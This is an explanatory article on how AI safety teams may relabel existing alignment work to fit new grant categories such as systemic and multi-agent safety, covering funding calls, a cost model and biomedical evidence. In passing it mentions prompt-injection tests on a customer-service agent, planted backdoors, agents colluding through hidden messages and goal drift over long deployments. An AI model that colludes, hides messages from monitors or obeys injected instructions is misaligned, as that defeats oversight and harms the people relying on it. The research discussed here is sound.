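# Relabeling of existing alignment work to fit new funding categories

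## The new funding categories and what relabeling means

In AI safety research, relabeling means describing a team's existing work in the vocabulary of a newer funding category. Most safety research so far has studied one AI system at a time: what it can do, how easily an attacker can trick it, and whether it pursues the goals its developers intended (alignment). Since 2024, several funders, including a British government institute and a group that includes Google DeepMind, have published calls for research proposals in areas they considered neglected. The new funding categories include the safety of societies that adopt AI and the safety of many interacting AI agents. A related but less well-funded literature studies agents that run for months. Did the calls lead to new research, or did funders pay for established kinds of research under new names?

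Suppose a funder receives two proposals. The first team has spent three years measuring how often a customer-service agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in an email. It proposes to do this again with the newest model, under the title "Systemic resilience of AI-enabled services". The second team wants to connect forty agents, run by a dozen simulated companies, to place orders with each other and settle invoices. It will insert one wrong price and record which agents pass the error on, which catch it, and how far it spreads before one does.

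Both might be good science, and the retitled test might be the better designed one. But it measures only a single agent, and its results would be the same if no other agents existed.

### What established safety research can show

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts automatically, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by recording the model's internal activity while it processes text, looking for patterns that go with a particular concept, and changing those patterns to see whether the output changes as predicted. One use is to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a facial-recognition system at a building's entrance that works normally until someone wears a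 certain piece of jewellery, then lets that person in. Any number of tests can miss such a backdoor, which is planted during training, if nobody happens to wear the jewellery.

In an evaluation, a researcher studies a model from the outside by giving it tasks and scoring the results, often to find out whether it has a dangerous ability such as helping with a cyberattack. Success is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Hendrycks and colleagues recall an image generator whose pictures improved markedly when users began adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to their requests, well after its release.

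Robustness research, such as the customer-service test, changes the conditions under which a model works and records when it fails. The condition may be a rare accident, like a stop sign hanging upside down, or a deliberate attack. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that research on attacks had focused too much on one simplified problem, in which the attacker can make only tiny changes to an image. A real attacker can rotate the image or do anything else that gets it past the detector.

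Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a format called the safety case to show how much their evidence proves, and several AI researchers have proposed borrowing it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has an objective, arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for the arguments, and a scope outside which the case does not apply. In the paper's sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the system is not capable enough to do such harm, and the evidence includes evaluation reports and reports from outside testers who tried to make it misbehave.

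Besides arguments from inability, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes arguments from control (the safeguards would hold even against a capable system), from trustworthiness (the system could do harm but will not) and, for much more powerful systems, from deference to credible AI advisers. Critics in older industries think the safety case format gives a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works. The format is still useful here, if only because anyone who writes a safety case has to list its premises, the claims on which the conclusion depends and for which research must supply evidence. A test of one model on one occasion provides no evidence for at least three of these premises.

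Safety is not compositional, meaning that systems that are safe alone can be unsafe together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a formal example. It defines a system as unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a program from a set of dangerous ones. It then constructs two families of agents, α and β, whose members are all safe in isolation on every input. Agent *i* from α and agent *j* from β are unsafe together exactly when *i* = *j*. Each agent is therefore safe with every partner from the other family except one, and examining how it behaves in isolation will not reveal that exception.

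One counterexample disproves a general rule, but it doesn't show how often real agents resemble the constructed ones. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give more ordinary, practical grounds for worry in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They point out that two agents can each be perfectly aligned with their owners and still end up in conflict because the owners want different things, and that errors which are tolerable in one agent may compound in a network. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that single-agent evaluations cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. That is probably too strong, since an agent that gives away secrets to any human who asks politely will presumably give them away to other agents too. Still, a safety case would need much more than evaluations that only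 sometimes predict these failures.

A second missing premise is that society can absorb the failures that do occur. Harm depends on the systems a model affects as well as on the model itself. The same AI-assisted intrusion briefly disrupts a hospital with working backups but is catastrophic for one without them. The UK's AI Security Institute distinguishes evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test whether a model can support a cyberattack, from systemic research, which examines how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and how to make it less so. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has this problem because it sets its limit in deaths per year, and estimating deaths from a test score requires assumptions about hospitals, power grids and the people who run them.

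An agent's behavior can also change over time. Many agents now keep a memory from one task to the next, and the software around them compresses old material to make room for new. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, describes how this compression can silently delete a safety instruction that looks unnecessary because it has not mattered yet. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that a production agent behaved reliably for weeks, then got worse after its memory was recompacted. Most of the models tested in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) did extremely well on short, static benchmarks, but many of them drifted from their goals under pressure from a long context.

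Such decay is hard to measure. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examines whether ordinary, harmless memories can make an agent less safe over months, with no attacker involved. The agent's weekly violations rise, but so do those of an agent without memory, because the stream of incoming emails changes over time. The effect of memory therefore has to be measured as the difference between the two agents. A safety case in the style of Buhl and colleagues has an expiry condition, but it and its allowances cover a model growing more capable through better prompting, better surrounding software and further training, not instructions that gradually lose their effect.

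### Where the category names came from

"Systemic safety" has two nearly opposite meanings. Hendrycks and colleagues used the phrase in 2021 for one of four problem areas, alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment. They meant using machine learning to address hazards in the surroundings of a machine-learning system. A well-built system can still fail, or be obtained by people who would misuse it, if the computers around it are insecure or the institutions in charge of it make bad decisions. They compared this to nuclear weapons, a reliable technology that misunderstanding and political turbulence made especially dangerous during the Cold War. They proposed building models that detect intruders and patch insecure code, and models that help political leaders and military commanders forecast events.

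The UK's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) explained in *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) that it had so far concentrated on models, although the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. Its *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, a list of answers for applicants, defines systemic AI safety as protecting societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment, and contrasts it with "model safety". The work need not involve machine learning. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gives an example of a suitable proposal, which was to curb fake images by intervening on the platforms that spread them rather than on the models that make them.

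Whether a project counts as "systemic" can depend on which of the two definitions the reader has in mind. They overlap in cyber defence, where a model that finds holes in hospital software would satisfy both. A forecasting assistant for ministers is a clear example under the 2021 definition but an awkward fit under the British one. A study of how schools cope with AI-written coursework clearly fits the British definition, since the institute names education as a sector of interest, but it fits the 2021 definition awkwardly because Hendrycks and colleagues confined themselves to technical work in machine learning.

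The retitled customer-service test fits neither. Hendrycks and colleagues had a separate heading for robustness, and the institute explicitly contrasted systemic safety with model safety. But the institute left some room for argument by calling its scope deliberately broad. In its introduction to the field, it also followed a sentence about priority areas with the remark that these "include evaluations of dangerous capabilities and safeguards". The context suggests that the remark describes the institute's earlier work, but an applicant proposing an evaluation could take it to mean that evaluations are in scope.

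The central document for multi-agent safety is the report by Hammond and colleagues, which sorts failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal fail to cooperate), conflict (agents with different goals fail to cooperate) and collusion (agents cooperate where nobody wants them to). It also lists seven risk factors, including network effects and security threats such as swarm attacks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone, and proposes controlled markets where these agents could trade under supervision.

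Both documents have close ties to organisations that then helped to launch the largest multi-agent funding call so far. Tomašev and his co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, published the report by Hammond and colleagues. In *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the foundation credits both works and a programme thesis by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with inspiring the call. It traces the ideas back through a line of predecessors to 1986, long before the funding category existed.

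The category is also less clearly separated from ordinary alignment work than its name suggests. Hammond and colleagues observe that a growing number of proposals for making AI safer are "implicitly multi-agent". For example, a model and another model that monitors it form a system of two agents. The foundation and its partners therefore limited their call to agents deployed by multiple actors, and Cooperative AI Foundation guidance lists the exclusions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly why the number of owners matters, by distinguishing three tiers. An organisation that runs every agent can change any part of the system on its own. In a shared marketplace, it can act only within rules that the participants have agreed on. On the open internet, there is no central authority to appeal to. The forty trading agents in the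 example belong to the shared marketplace tier.

Long-deployment safety is research on whether a system that was safe when tested stays safe over months of use. It is the least settled of the categories. Most of its literature dates from 2026, and none of the calls in the table below lists it as a separate subject.

The sums in the table need care because not every call reserves all its money for a new category. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes the Challenge Fund as support for work on pressing questions in AI safety and security generally. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the four subjects as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, and only the last is systemic in the British sense. The Alignment Project, described in Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*, is a general alignment call included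 for contrast. The sum for the Cooperative AI Foundation's first call is what the foundation had awarded by the time of its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, when two more applications were still under revision. The figures for the systemic grants come from the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, and those for the 2026 fund come from the foundation and from Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

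| Date | Call | Funder | Sum | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced May 2024, opened October 2024 | Systemic AI Safety Grants | UK government, through the AI Safety Institute | £8.5m in total; £4m in the first phase, up to £200,000 per project | Protecting society and infrastructure from the risks of AI deployment |
| 2024, four deadlines | Cooperative AI research grants | Cooperative AI Foundation | About £660,000 for three projects | Cooperative AI |
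| March 2025 | Challenge Fund | UK government, through the AI Security Institute | £5m; £50,000 to £200,000 per project | Safeguards, control, alignment, societal resilience |
| 2025 | Alignment Project | AI Security Institute with Canadian, industrial and philanthropic partners | £15m | Reducing the risks from misaligned AI systems |
| June 2026 | Fund for Multi-Agent Safety | Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, with support from Google.org | Up to $10m; up to $1m per project | Large ecosystems of interacting agents that multiple actors deploy |

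Other programmes overlap with these. In its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, the Foresight Institute seeks work on preventing collusion and on coordination in groups of humans and AIs. Schmidt Sciences, a co-funder of the 2026 call, also runs a general programme on trustworthy AI, whose first aim is to characterise and forecast misalignment. The Cooperative AI Foundation continued its own grants and replaced its earlier descriptions of the research areas with more specific ones in *Research Grants 2025*.

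### Four things a grant can pay for

Projects like these are worth sorting into four outcomes, because "new or relabeled" is too coarse a distinction. Telling the outcomes apart requires looking at the team's previous work as well as the proposal.

A relabeled project keeps the question, method and test setting of the team's earlier work but describes them in the funding category's terms. The customer-service test is a clear example. A project still counts as relabeled if it uses a newer model, because the team would have switched to the latest model anyway.

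An interpretability group might have a technique for detecting, from a model's internal activity, when the model is concealing something. The group could apply it to two agents that may be passing each other hidden messages inside innocent-looking text. This would be an extended project, meaning one that applies an existing alignment method to a question that arises only within the category. Here the question is about collusion, which requires at least two agents. A portfolio (all the projects funded under one call) could use only interpretability and evaluation methods and still contain no relabeled projects, so counting methods is a poor way to count relabeling.

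Imported projects bring in an established line of work from another field, such as game theory or accident investigation. Economists who have modelled how one bank's collapse drags down others might apply their equations to agents that owe each other money. The Cooperative AI Foundation, for example, made a grant of roughly this kind when it paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in a laboratory that studies how learning agents take account of each other's learning. An imported project may be routine for the team but can be the most unfamiliar project on the list to people who have spent their careers studying single models.

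The remaining category is the new project, whose question and approach are new to both the team and the safety field. One candidate is the proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to monitor a large network of agents for signs that it can routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for the formation of stable, tightly connected clusters that act as its "intelligence cores". The first team to build a working detector of this sort would have a fair claim to novelty. A strict judge might still call the project imported, because the statistics for finding clusters come from network science. Hardly any research is entirely new, so coders sorting real projects need rules for borderline cases like this one.

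Whether the trading-agents proposal counts as extended, imported or relabeled work depends on the team. It would be an extended project for a group that has always evaluated single agents, and an imported one for specialists in financial contagion. For a group that had studied cascades between agents for years before any funding call existed, it would be a relabeled project by the definition above, even though the work fits the category perfectly and supplies evidence for a premise that single-model tests leave unsupported. Calling a project relabeled describes its continuity with earlier work and does not accuse the people who carry it out. Relabeling is also separate from safetywashing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or nothing.

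### Whether the grant made a difference

A project's novelty also does not determine its additionality, meaning whether the research would not have been done without the grant. Suppose the contracts of the two researchers who run the customer-service test end in March and nobody else will renew them. The grant then funds a test that would not otherwise exist, though under a misleading title. Suppose also that a company that operates an agent marketplace had already assigned engineers to the cascade study before it heard of the funding call. That project is new, but the grant changes only who pays for it.

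Funders have sought both additional research and unfamiliar groups, though not always in the same call. The AI Security Institute wants Challenge Fund applicants to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is close to a definition of additionality. For the systemic grants, its stated goal was instead to support groups of which it had "little awareness" or which it had so far underestimated. A little-known laboratory could meet that goal by continuing its usual work, while a well-known one might miss it even with a very original idea.

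A published list of winners doesn't show what would have happened without the money. The closest available evidence would be the later work of applicants who narrowly lost. If most of them did the research anyway, the grants led to little additional research. The institute had a rare opportunity to collect this kind of evidence. In its answers to applicants, it reserved the right to choose partly at random which proposals went on to the expert panel. If it did so, comparing the later publications of applicants who were randomly selected with those of applicants who were randomly rejected would give a fair estimate of the effect of being shortlisted.

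## Why a researcher would relabel rather than change direction

Applicants decide what kind of proposal to write before reviewers see anything, and reviewers can choose only among the proposals they receive. Many of those proposals can be relabeled projects even if nobody is being cynical, because changing subject has costs for a team that hardly any grant covers.

### Four ways to answer a call

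The team in the earlier example has spent three years testing whether a customer-service agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in emails. A funder then publishes a call on multi-agent safety. The team's leader checks its scope and budget, then compares it with what her team already has: several hundred test emails, the software that runs them, a paper under review, and a doctoral student halfway through a thesis on the results.

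The researcher could redescribe the work by calling the emails "messages from other agents" and changing nothing else. She could extend it by letting the deceived agent write to a second company's agent and recording whether the hostile instruction spreads. She could change direction by dropping the emails and building the simulated market of forty trading agents. Or she could decide not to apply for the funding.

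A researcher can relabel her work without choosing to. An email from a stranger's AI assistant is a message from another agent, and Hammond and colleagues themselves described a growing number of safety proposals as implicitly multi-agent. Someone who has studied hostile emails for three years may read the funding call and sincerely conclude that she has been doing multi-agent safety all along.

### When relabeling pays

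Suppose, unrealistically, that she cares only about research money. Let G be the grant. Let p_old be the chance of winning it with the existing work under a new description, and p_new the chance of winning it with a project that really does change direction. Changing direction costs S (retraining, new software, lost time), and for now assume that the team pays S only if it wins. Relabeling then pays when

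p_old × G > p_new × (G − S)

The table shows this calculation in thousands of pounds. The grant of 200 was the maximum for one project in the first phase of the British systemic grants. The other numbers, a 5% chance for the old work and a 10% chance for a new direction, are invented.

| Grant | Cost of changing direction | Value of relabeling | Value of changing direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120, all after the award | 5% × 200 = 10 | 10% × (200 − 120) = 8 |
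| 200 | 80, all after the award | 5% × 200 = 10 | 10% × (200 − 80) = 12 |
| 400 | 120, all after the award | 5% × 400 = 20 | 10% × (400 − 120) = 28 |
| 200 | 80, with 20 of it before the award | 5% × 200 = 10 | 10% × (200 − 60) − 20 = −6 |

Suppose a grant is worth G, changing direction costs S, and the chance of winning the grant is p_old with relabeled work and p_new after changing direction. The two options break even when S = G × (1 − p_old / p_new), so the chances affect the choice only through their ratio. An applicant who doubles her chances by changing direction should be willing to spend up to half the grant on the change, whether her chances rise from 5% to 10% or from 20% to 40%. With a grant of 200, she breaks even at 100, so relabeling is the better choice if changing direction costs 120 and the worse one if it costs 80. If reviewers trust an established track record so much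 that p_new is no higher than p_old, relabeling is the better choice however large the grant.

Larger grants favour changing direction, because the cost of the change doesn't grow with the grant. This holds even if the funder's total budget is fixed. Doubling the size of each grant means making half as many, which halves everyone's chances but keeps the ratio between them the same. In the example with a cost of 120, doubling the grants in this way would make relabeling worth 10 and changing direction worth 14.

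The last row is probably the most realistic, because reviewers like to see early results and a team changing direction has to pay for them before it knows whether it has won. The customer-service team already has three years of early results. Money spent before the award counts in full, whereas money to be spent afterwards is weighted by the 10% chance of having to spend it. Where the total cost is 80, spending a little over £2,200 of it in advance, or about one week of one person's work at £60 an hour, is enough to eliminate the advantage of changing direction.

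Extending the old work is often better than both alternatives. If letting the deceived agent write to a second agent costs 30 and gives an 8% chance of funding, it is worth 8% × 170, or 13.6, which is more than either alternative in the first two rows. The extension needs little preparation and shows reviewers something a single-agent test couldn't.

Not applying is the best option only when no proposal the team could write is worth the time it takes. Most applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation report spending 20 to 30 hours on an application. At £60 an hour, 25 hours cost £1,500, which a 0.75% chance of a £200,000 grant would cover. On those numbers, even a proposal with little chance of success is worth submitting, so a funder should expect many of them. The foundation also accepts more than one proposal from the same applicant, so the leader could submit both the retitled test and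 the trading market and let the reviewers decide.

Researchers don't maximise grant income. Many would take a smaller chance of money to work on a question they find more important, and S might even be negative for someone who is tired of hostile emails. The arithmetic therefore may not describe any one person well. The conclusion about a whole pool of applicants is less affected, as long as most of them find changing subject somewhat hard. Economists have studied whether this is true in other sciences.

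### What makes changing direction expensive

Short grants make it harder to change direction. A team that needs a year to learn a new subject has one productive year left on a two-year grant, the longest the Cooperative AI Foundation gives, but six on a seven-year grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American funder of biomedical research, recently extended its grants from five years to seven. According to Myers and Tham (2023), the institute reasoned that years of stable support let researchers take more risk. That is the institute's reasoning and not a measured effect, but the arithmetic above supports it.

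Changing direction would also disrupt the people already working on the old subject. A doctoral student can't start a new thesis halfway through, and the team may lose her if the old work loses its funding. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* argues that gaps in funding affect whom scientists hire and how they structure their research over time. A team leader with salaries to pay in six months has a strong reason to prefer a proposal she can already defend.

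A publication record, by contrast, mainly affects the chances of winning funding. Ten papers on hostile instructions make a reviewer confident that the team can produce an eleventh, but give much less reason to think it can run a simulated market. The record therefore raises p_old but may do little for p_new.

Changing direction can also require more compute and data. Testing a market of forty agents takes at least forty times as much computing per round of trading as testing one agent, and researchers have to repeat the rounds to find out whether a cascade was a fluke. Realistic data may be harder to get than computing time, because the companies that run agents own the records of what those agents did.

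However, AI researchers have some advantages over most experimental scientists. They work largely in software and can often use the same models for a new question. In biomedicine, a single piece of laboratory equipment routinely costs more than $100,000.

### How much money moves biomedical scientists

The best measurements of these costs come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Most NIH applicants propose whatever they like, but the agency also publishes targeted calls, each offering roughly $2–3 million for work on a narrow subject such as therapy for opioid abuse. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how willing scientists are to change direction for money.

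The NIH's calls serve a similar purpose to those in AI safety. NIH staff told Myers that they write them to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said one aim was to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected".

Myers paired every scientist who might have applied with every call, producing 20.2 million pairs. For each pair, he measured how closely the scientist's earlier publications resembled the text of the call and checked whether the scientist applied. Scientists applied in only about one pair in 1,800, mostly because many pairs matched scientists with calls outside their field, such as a virologist with a call on brain tumours. The chance of applying rose steeply with similarity. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020),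 the effect of being in the top percentile of similarity was roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile.

Money mattered much less than similarity. A comparison that ignored competition would exaggerate the difference, because calls offering more money attract more competitors, which deters some scientists who do want the money. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist would have expected and adjusted for that number. In the checks reported in the appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, a standard increase in similarity still raised the chance of applying by three to six times as much as a standard increase in money did.

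Myers used these two effects to calculate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. In his lecture *The Economics of Science* (2023), he put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that a 10% rise in expected funding changes how similar a scientist's next project is to her past work by about 1%. A change of one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this increase at an extra $1 million a year. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million for a 30% change, far more than any common type of NIH grant provides.

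One standard deviation is a smaller change in research direction than it sounds. Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and describes three possible next projects, spaced one standard deviation apart: a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new way to monitor genetic changes in viruses. Anyone outside virology would see all three as the same direction.

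Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the call's objectives. So targeted money did change what people worked on, which is evidence against the view that calls only pay for what applicants would have done anyway. It is less clear how long the change lasted. In 2019 Myers wrote that the effect faded after four to five years, but in a 2023 lecture he said without qualification that the redirections persist.

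The dollar figures probably don't carry over to AI safety. They include the cost of monkeys and microscopes, and they come from scientists with long training in narrow specialties, whereas many people in AI safety have already changed subject at least once. If the fourfold figure did hold, a team used to the Cooperative AI Foundation's median grant of about £150,000 would want something like £600,000 to move one standard deviation. When the foundation reported that median, its largest grant was £385,000. But the fourfold figure refers to expected funding, so if the new direction doubles the chance of winning, the grant only has to double.

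The ordering seems more likely to carry over. People apply to calls that are close to what they already do, and extra money changes this only slowly. Part of this has nothing to do with relabeling, because a call on agent collusion should attract people who already study it. But a funder who wants to fill a gap will get applications mainly from people whose work is already close to it.

Among the scientists in Myers's data who did apply, the distance between their proposal and their earlier papers didn't match, one for one, the distance between those papers and the call. This is roughly what one would expect if applicants moved only part of the way toward the call, though it could also be a quirk of the measure. Myers compared texts, so a proposal in new vocabulary might look like a larger change than it was. His finding about who applies is less exposed to this problem, because applicants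 can't reword papers they have already published.

### How scientists describe adapting to their funding

Statistics on who applied can't show what applicants were thinking when they wrote their proposals, so sociologists of science have interviewed them. Grit Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities, where shrinking budgets had made them more dependent on outside grants. The physicists had developed strategies for choosing funders and for adapting their research. These strategies differed between the two countries, because funding conditions differed, and between top scientists and the rest.

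Laudel found that adaptation affected the content of the research, including its quality and how innovative it was. Scientists who change the content of their research are doing more than relabeling it. But the change may not be the one the funder wanted, and it can make the work less original.

Later studies also describe researchers adapting their work to funding. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, identifies four responses: changing the resource environment, acquiring resources, using them differently, and adapting the content of research. Laudel, Thomas and Ramos-Vielba (2022), in *Hunting or gathering; feasting or starving*, argue that researchers see a funding landscape specific to their field and respond to it in observable and probably predictable ways. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares biomedical researchers at one Danish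 university who worked in research centres with generous private funding with others in an ordinary department that had lost out. Scientists there felt considerable pressure to adapt their research as competition grew and funding concentrated on fewer specialties. Serrano Velarde (2018), in *The Way We Ask for Money*, cites evidence that researchers in competitive systems tend to fit their agendas to funding programmes and avoid risky projects altogether.

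Laudel thought that her findings would generalise to resource-intensive fields that had moved from regular budgets to external grants. University groups in AI safety fit this description reasonably well, and independent non-profits that depend on successive grants may feel the pressure even more. A safety team inside a large AI company fits it badly, since its salaries don't depend on a £200,000 award. If physicists in Germany and Australia responded differently because their funding differed, AI safety researchers may not respond like either group.

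### What people in AI safety have said

First-hand accounts are much scarcer in AI safety. Alignment researchers seem to have published hardly anything about how they fitted a particular proposal to a systemic, multi-agent or long-deployment funding call. Complaints about safety funding in general are easier to find, but they tend to be about what the field chooses to study, such as the claim that philanthropists pay for too much routine testing, which is different from a researcher admitting to having retitled a routine test.

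The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds one of the new categories, tells applicants that the most common reason for rejection is that a proposal is not sufficiently in scope. This fits the model's prediction that researchers will apply even when their chances are low, and it suggests that many applicants submit existing work. Other explanations are just as possible, such as honest confusion about a young field whose boundaries the foundation has deliberately kept wide. The foundation doesn't say how many proposals it rejects for this reason, and these rejections can't show how often relabeled work gets funded.

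A well-meaning funder can make relabeling easier. Under the same guidance, applicants who are unsure can send the foundation a short description of their idea in advance, but the foundation warns that it can usually comment only on how well the project fits the scope. This is sensible and saves people weeks of wasted work. It also lets the leader of the customer-service team find out by email whether "messages from other agents" is close enough, though she can't find out as easily whether her team would be any good at building a market.

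The foundation also says that it tries to avoid funding work that would probably happen soon without its support, but that this is often hard to evaluate. Its one example is research with commercially valuable results, which can usually get funding elsewhere. An academic test that the team would have run anyway is harder to identify, because there is no interested investor to indicate that it would happen without the grant.

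Accounts by alignment researchers who changed direction for one of these calls are just as scarce, so the best counter-evidence is again biomedical. Myers notes that changes of around 30% are common in his data, although he estimates that they should take about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant pays. Presumably the people who moved found it unusually easy because they had just finished a project, lost a collaborator, or wanted to do something else. Myers also knew of no grant meant to let a laboratory change its focus rather than produce results. A funder that wanted more changes of direction could try paying for one directly, by covering six months of salary and computing time before any results were due.

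A funder could instead look for people who would barely have to change direction, such as economists who study bank failure and could apply their equations to trading agents. For them S is small, and their early results are already published. The Cooperative AI Foundation explicitly welcomes applicants from outside computer science.

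## How funders screen proposals for new work

A funder can try to keep relabeled projects out of its portfolio by writing rules that make them ineligible, and by asking reviewers to prefer less familiar work among the eligible proposals. The British systemic safety call of 2024, the Challenge Fund of 2025 and the multi-agent call of 2026 differ mainly in how much of this screening is left to reviewers.

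### What the three calls ask for

The systemic call had few rules about subject. The AI Safety Institute described its scope as "deliberately broad" and accepted studies of how societies might be vulnerable to advanced AI over the next two to five years, new data on how to respond, and tests of possible remedies. An applicant could write about schools, courts, newspapers or hospitals. The institute wanted outsiders to tell it what problems AI would cause, so it had little basis for ruling topics out in advance. It would give priority to concrete approaches to significant risks, according to its official notice, *Systemic Safety Grants* (2024).

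Such a broad scope gives reviewers few grounds for rejecting a loosely related proposal, but applicants also have less reason to misdescribe their work. A team that studies how schools handle AI-written coursework could say so openly. Relabeling is more tempting when a call is narrow, so a stricter funder should expect fewer irrelevant proposals but more convincing relabeling. The institute's wish to fund groups it knew little about doesn't address relabeling, because it concerns the applicant rather than the project.

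When the AI Security Institute opened the Challenge Fund in March 2025, it named priority areas but welcomed other topics. In the additionality clause quoted earlier, it also asked for research that would not happen without the grant. The Institute's official listing, *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025), repeats the clause and includes "novel, cutting-edge research projects" among the fund's objectives. Additionality is the right criterion, but only applicants know whether they meet it, and they all have a reason to say they do. The leader of the customer-service team could even say so truthfully if her researchers' contracts were about to end.

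The fund's original payment terms worked against this clause. The institute planned to pay only after a project had ended and it had approved a final evaluation report, although it would consider part payments case by case. A team that can fund a whole project upfront is more likely than most to be able to do it without the grant. The terms didn't rule out additional research, because universities can advance money against a signed agreement, but they were hardest on organisations without reserves, which depend most on the grant. After three months and more than a hundred applications, the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* announced that successful applicants would be paid monthly in arrears, which the institute hoped would help smaller organisations in particular.

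The funders of the multi-agent call relied much more on rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten kinds of proposal they will not fund. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* includes the same list below the full research agenda, so applicants can see how close an acceptable project may come to each exclusion.

### What each exclusion blocks

The funders exclude work on the alignment, interpretability, robustness and oversight of individual agents, and on defences against hostile instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. The customer-service team therefore can't qualify by calling its emails "messages from other agents", because the test still measures how one agent responds to an attack. The extended version, in which the deceived agent writes to a second company's agent, has a much better chance, since the agenda includes evaluations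 of how attacks spread between agents. It also includes extending AI control (methods for limiting the harm a model can do even if it is trying to do harm) to groups of agents.

This exclusion mostly separates relabeled projects from extended ones, but it could also rule out useful prevention work. If a better defence made each agent ignore nine out of ten hostile instructions, and the agents failed independently, only one instruction in a thousand would get through a chain of three agents. A purely single-agent project would then have greatly improved multi-agent safety. The funders reply that other channels already pay for such work.

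Capability research is out of scope unless it has a clear safety motivation. The funders will reject a proposal "regardless of framing" if it mainly offers better performance on some task and treats safety as a side issue or adds it afterwards. This is the most direct reference to relabeling in any of the three calls. A laboratory that has built a team of coding agents can't qualify by adding a section on what happens when one of them fails. But reviewers see a plan rather than finished work, and an applicant can still rewrite the plan to present safety first.

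The capability rule may also exclude some defensive research. An agent that can better detect when a trading partner is bluffing is harder to cheat, but also a better negotiator. The Cooperative AI Foundation exists to make advanced AI better at cooperating, and it tries to favour skills that benefit everyone over skills that are just as useful for deception. Under the joint call, even general improvements in cooperation need a clear safety motivation, so a project close to the foundation's mission could be ineligible.

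A related rule excludes training methods and written principles that make individual agents more cooperative if the researchers evaluate them on only one or two agents. Without this rule, a team could rename ordinary alignment training as cooperation research. Applicants can satisfy the rule by testing the method in a larger population of agents, though this makes cheap pilot studies harder to propose.

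The funders' exclusion of toy systems mainly blocks imported projects that stay too close to their original field. For decades, game theorists have studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players keep choosing whether to cooperate or betray each other. Replacing the players with language models is easy and may reveal little about agents that have tools and long memories. The funders reject such games and simple auctions unless the applicant has a credible method for extending the results to realistic environments.

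This exclusion seems the most likely to make funders miss good research. Researchers can often prove things in simple settings that they can't prove in realistic ones. The formal counterexample described earlier, in which agents are safe alone and unsafe in certain pairs, involves no frontier model. In its agenda, Schmidt Sciences credits stylised games with important progress, but it asks for formal definitions of collective agency that researchers can apply to realistic settings. Realism also costs money, which favours teams with large computing budgets. The funders partly make up for this by inviting research on smaller models that could stand in for frontier agents.

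The funders also exclude solutions in which one party controls all the agents. This prevents researchers from presenting ordinary oversight work as multi-agent safety because a model and its monitor are two agents. The drawback is that a single actor runs the agents in most present-day cases, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* acknowledges, and most records of real failures presumably come from those cases. The rule covers only solutions, so a team might still use one company's agents to study how errors spread, as long as its remedy would work without a central controller.

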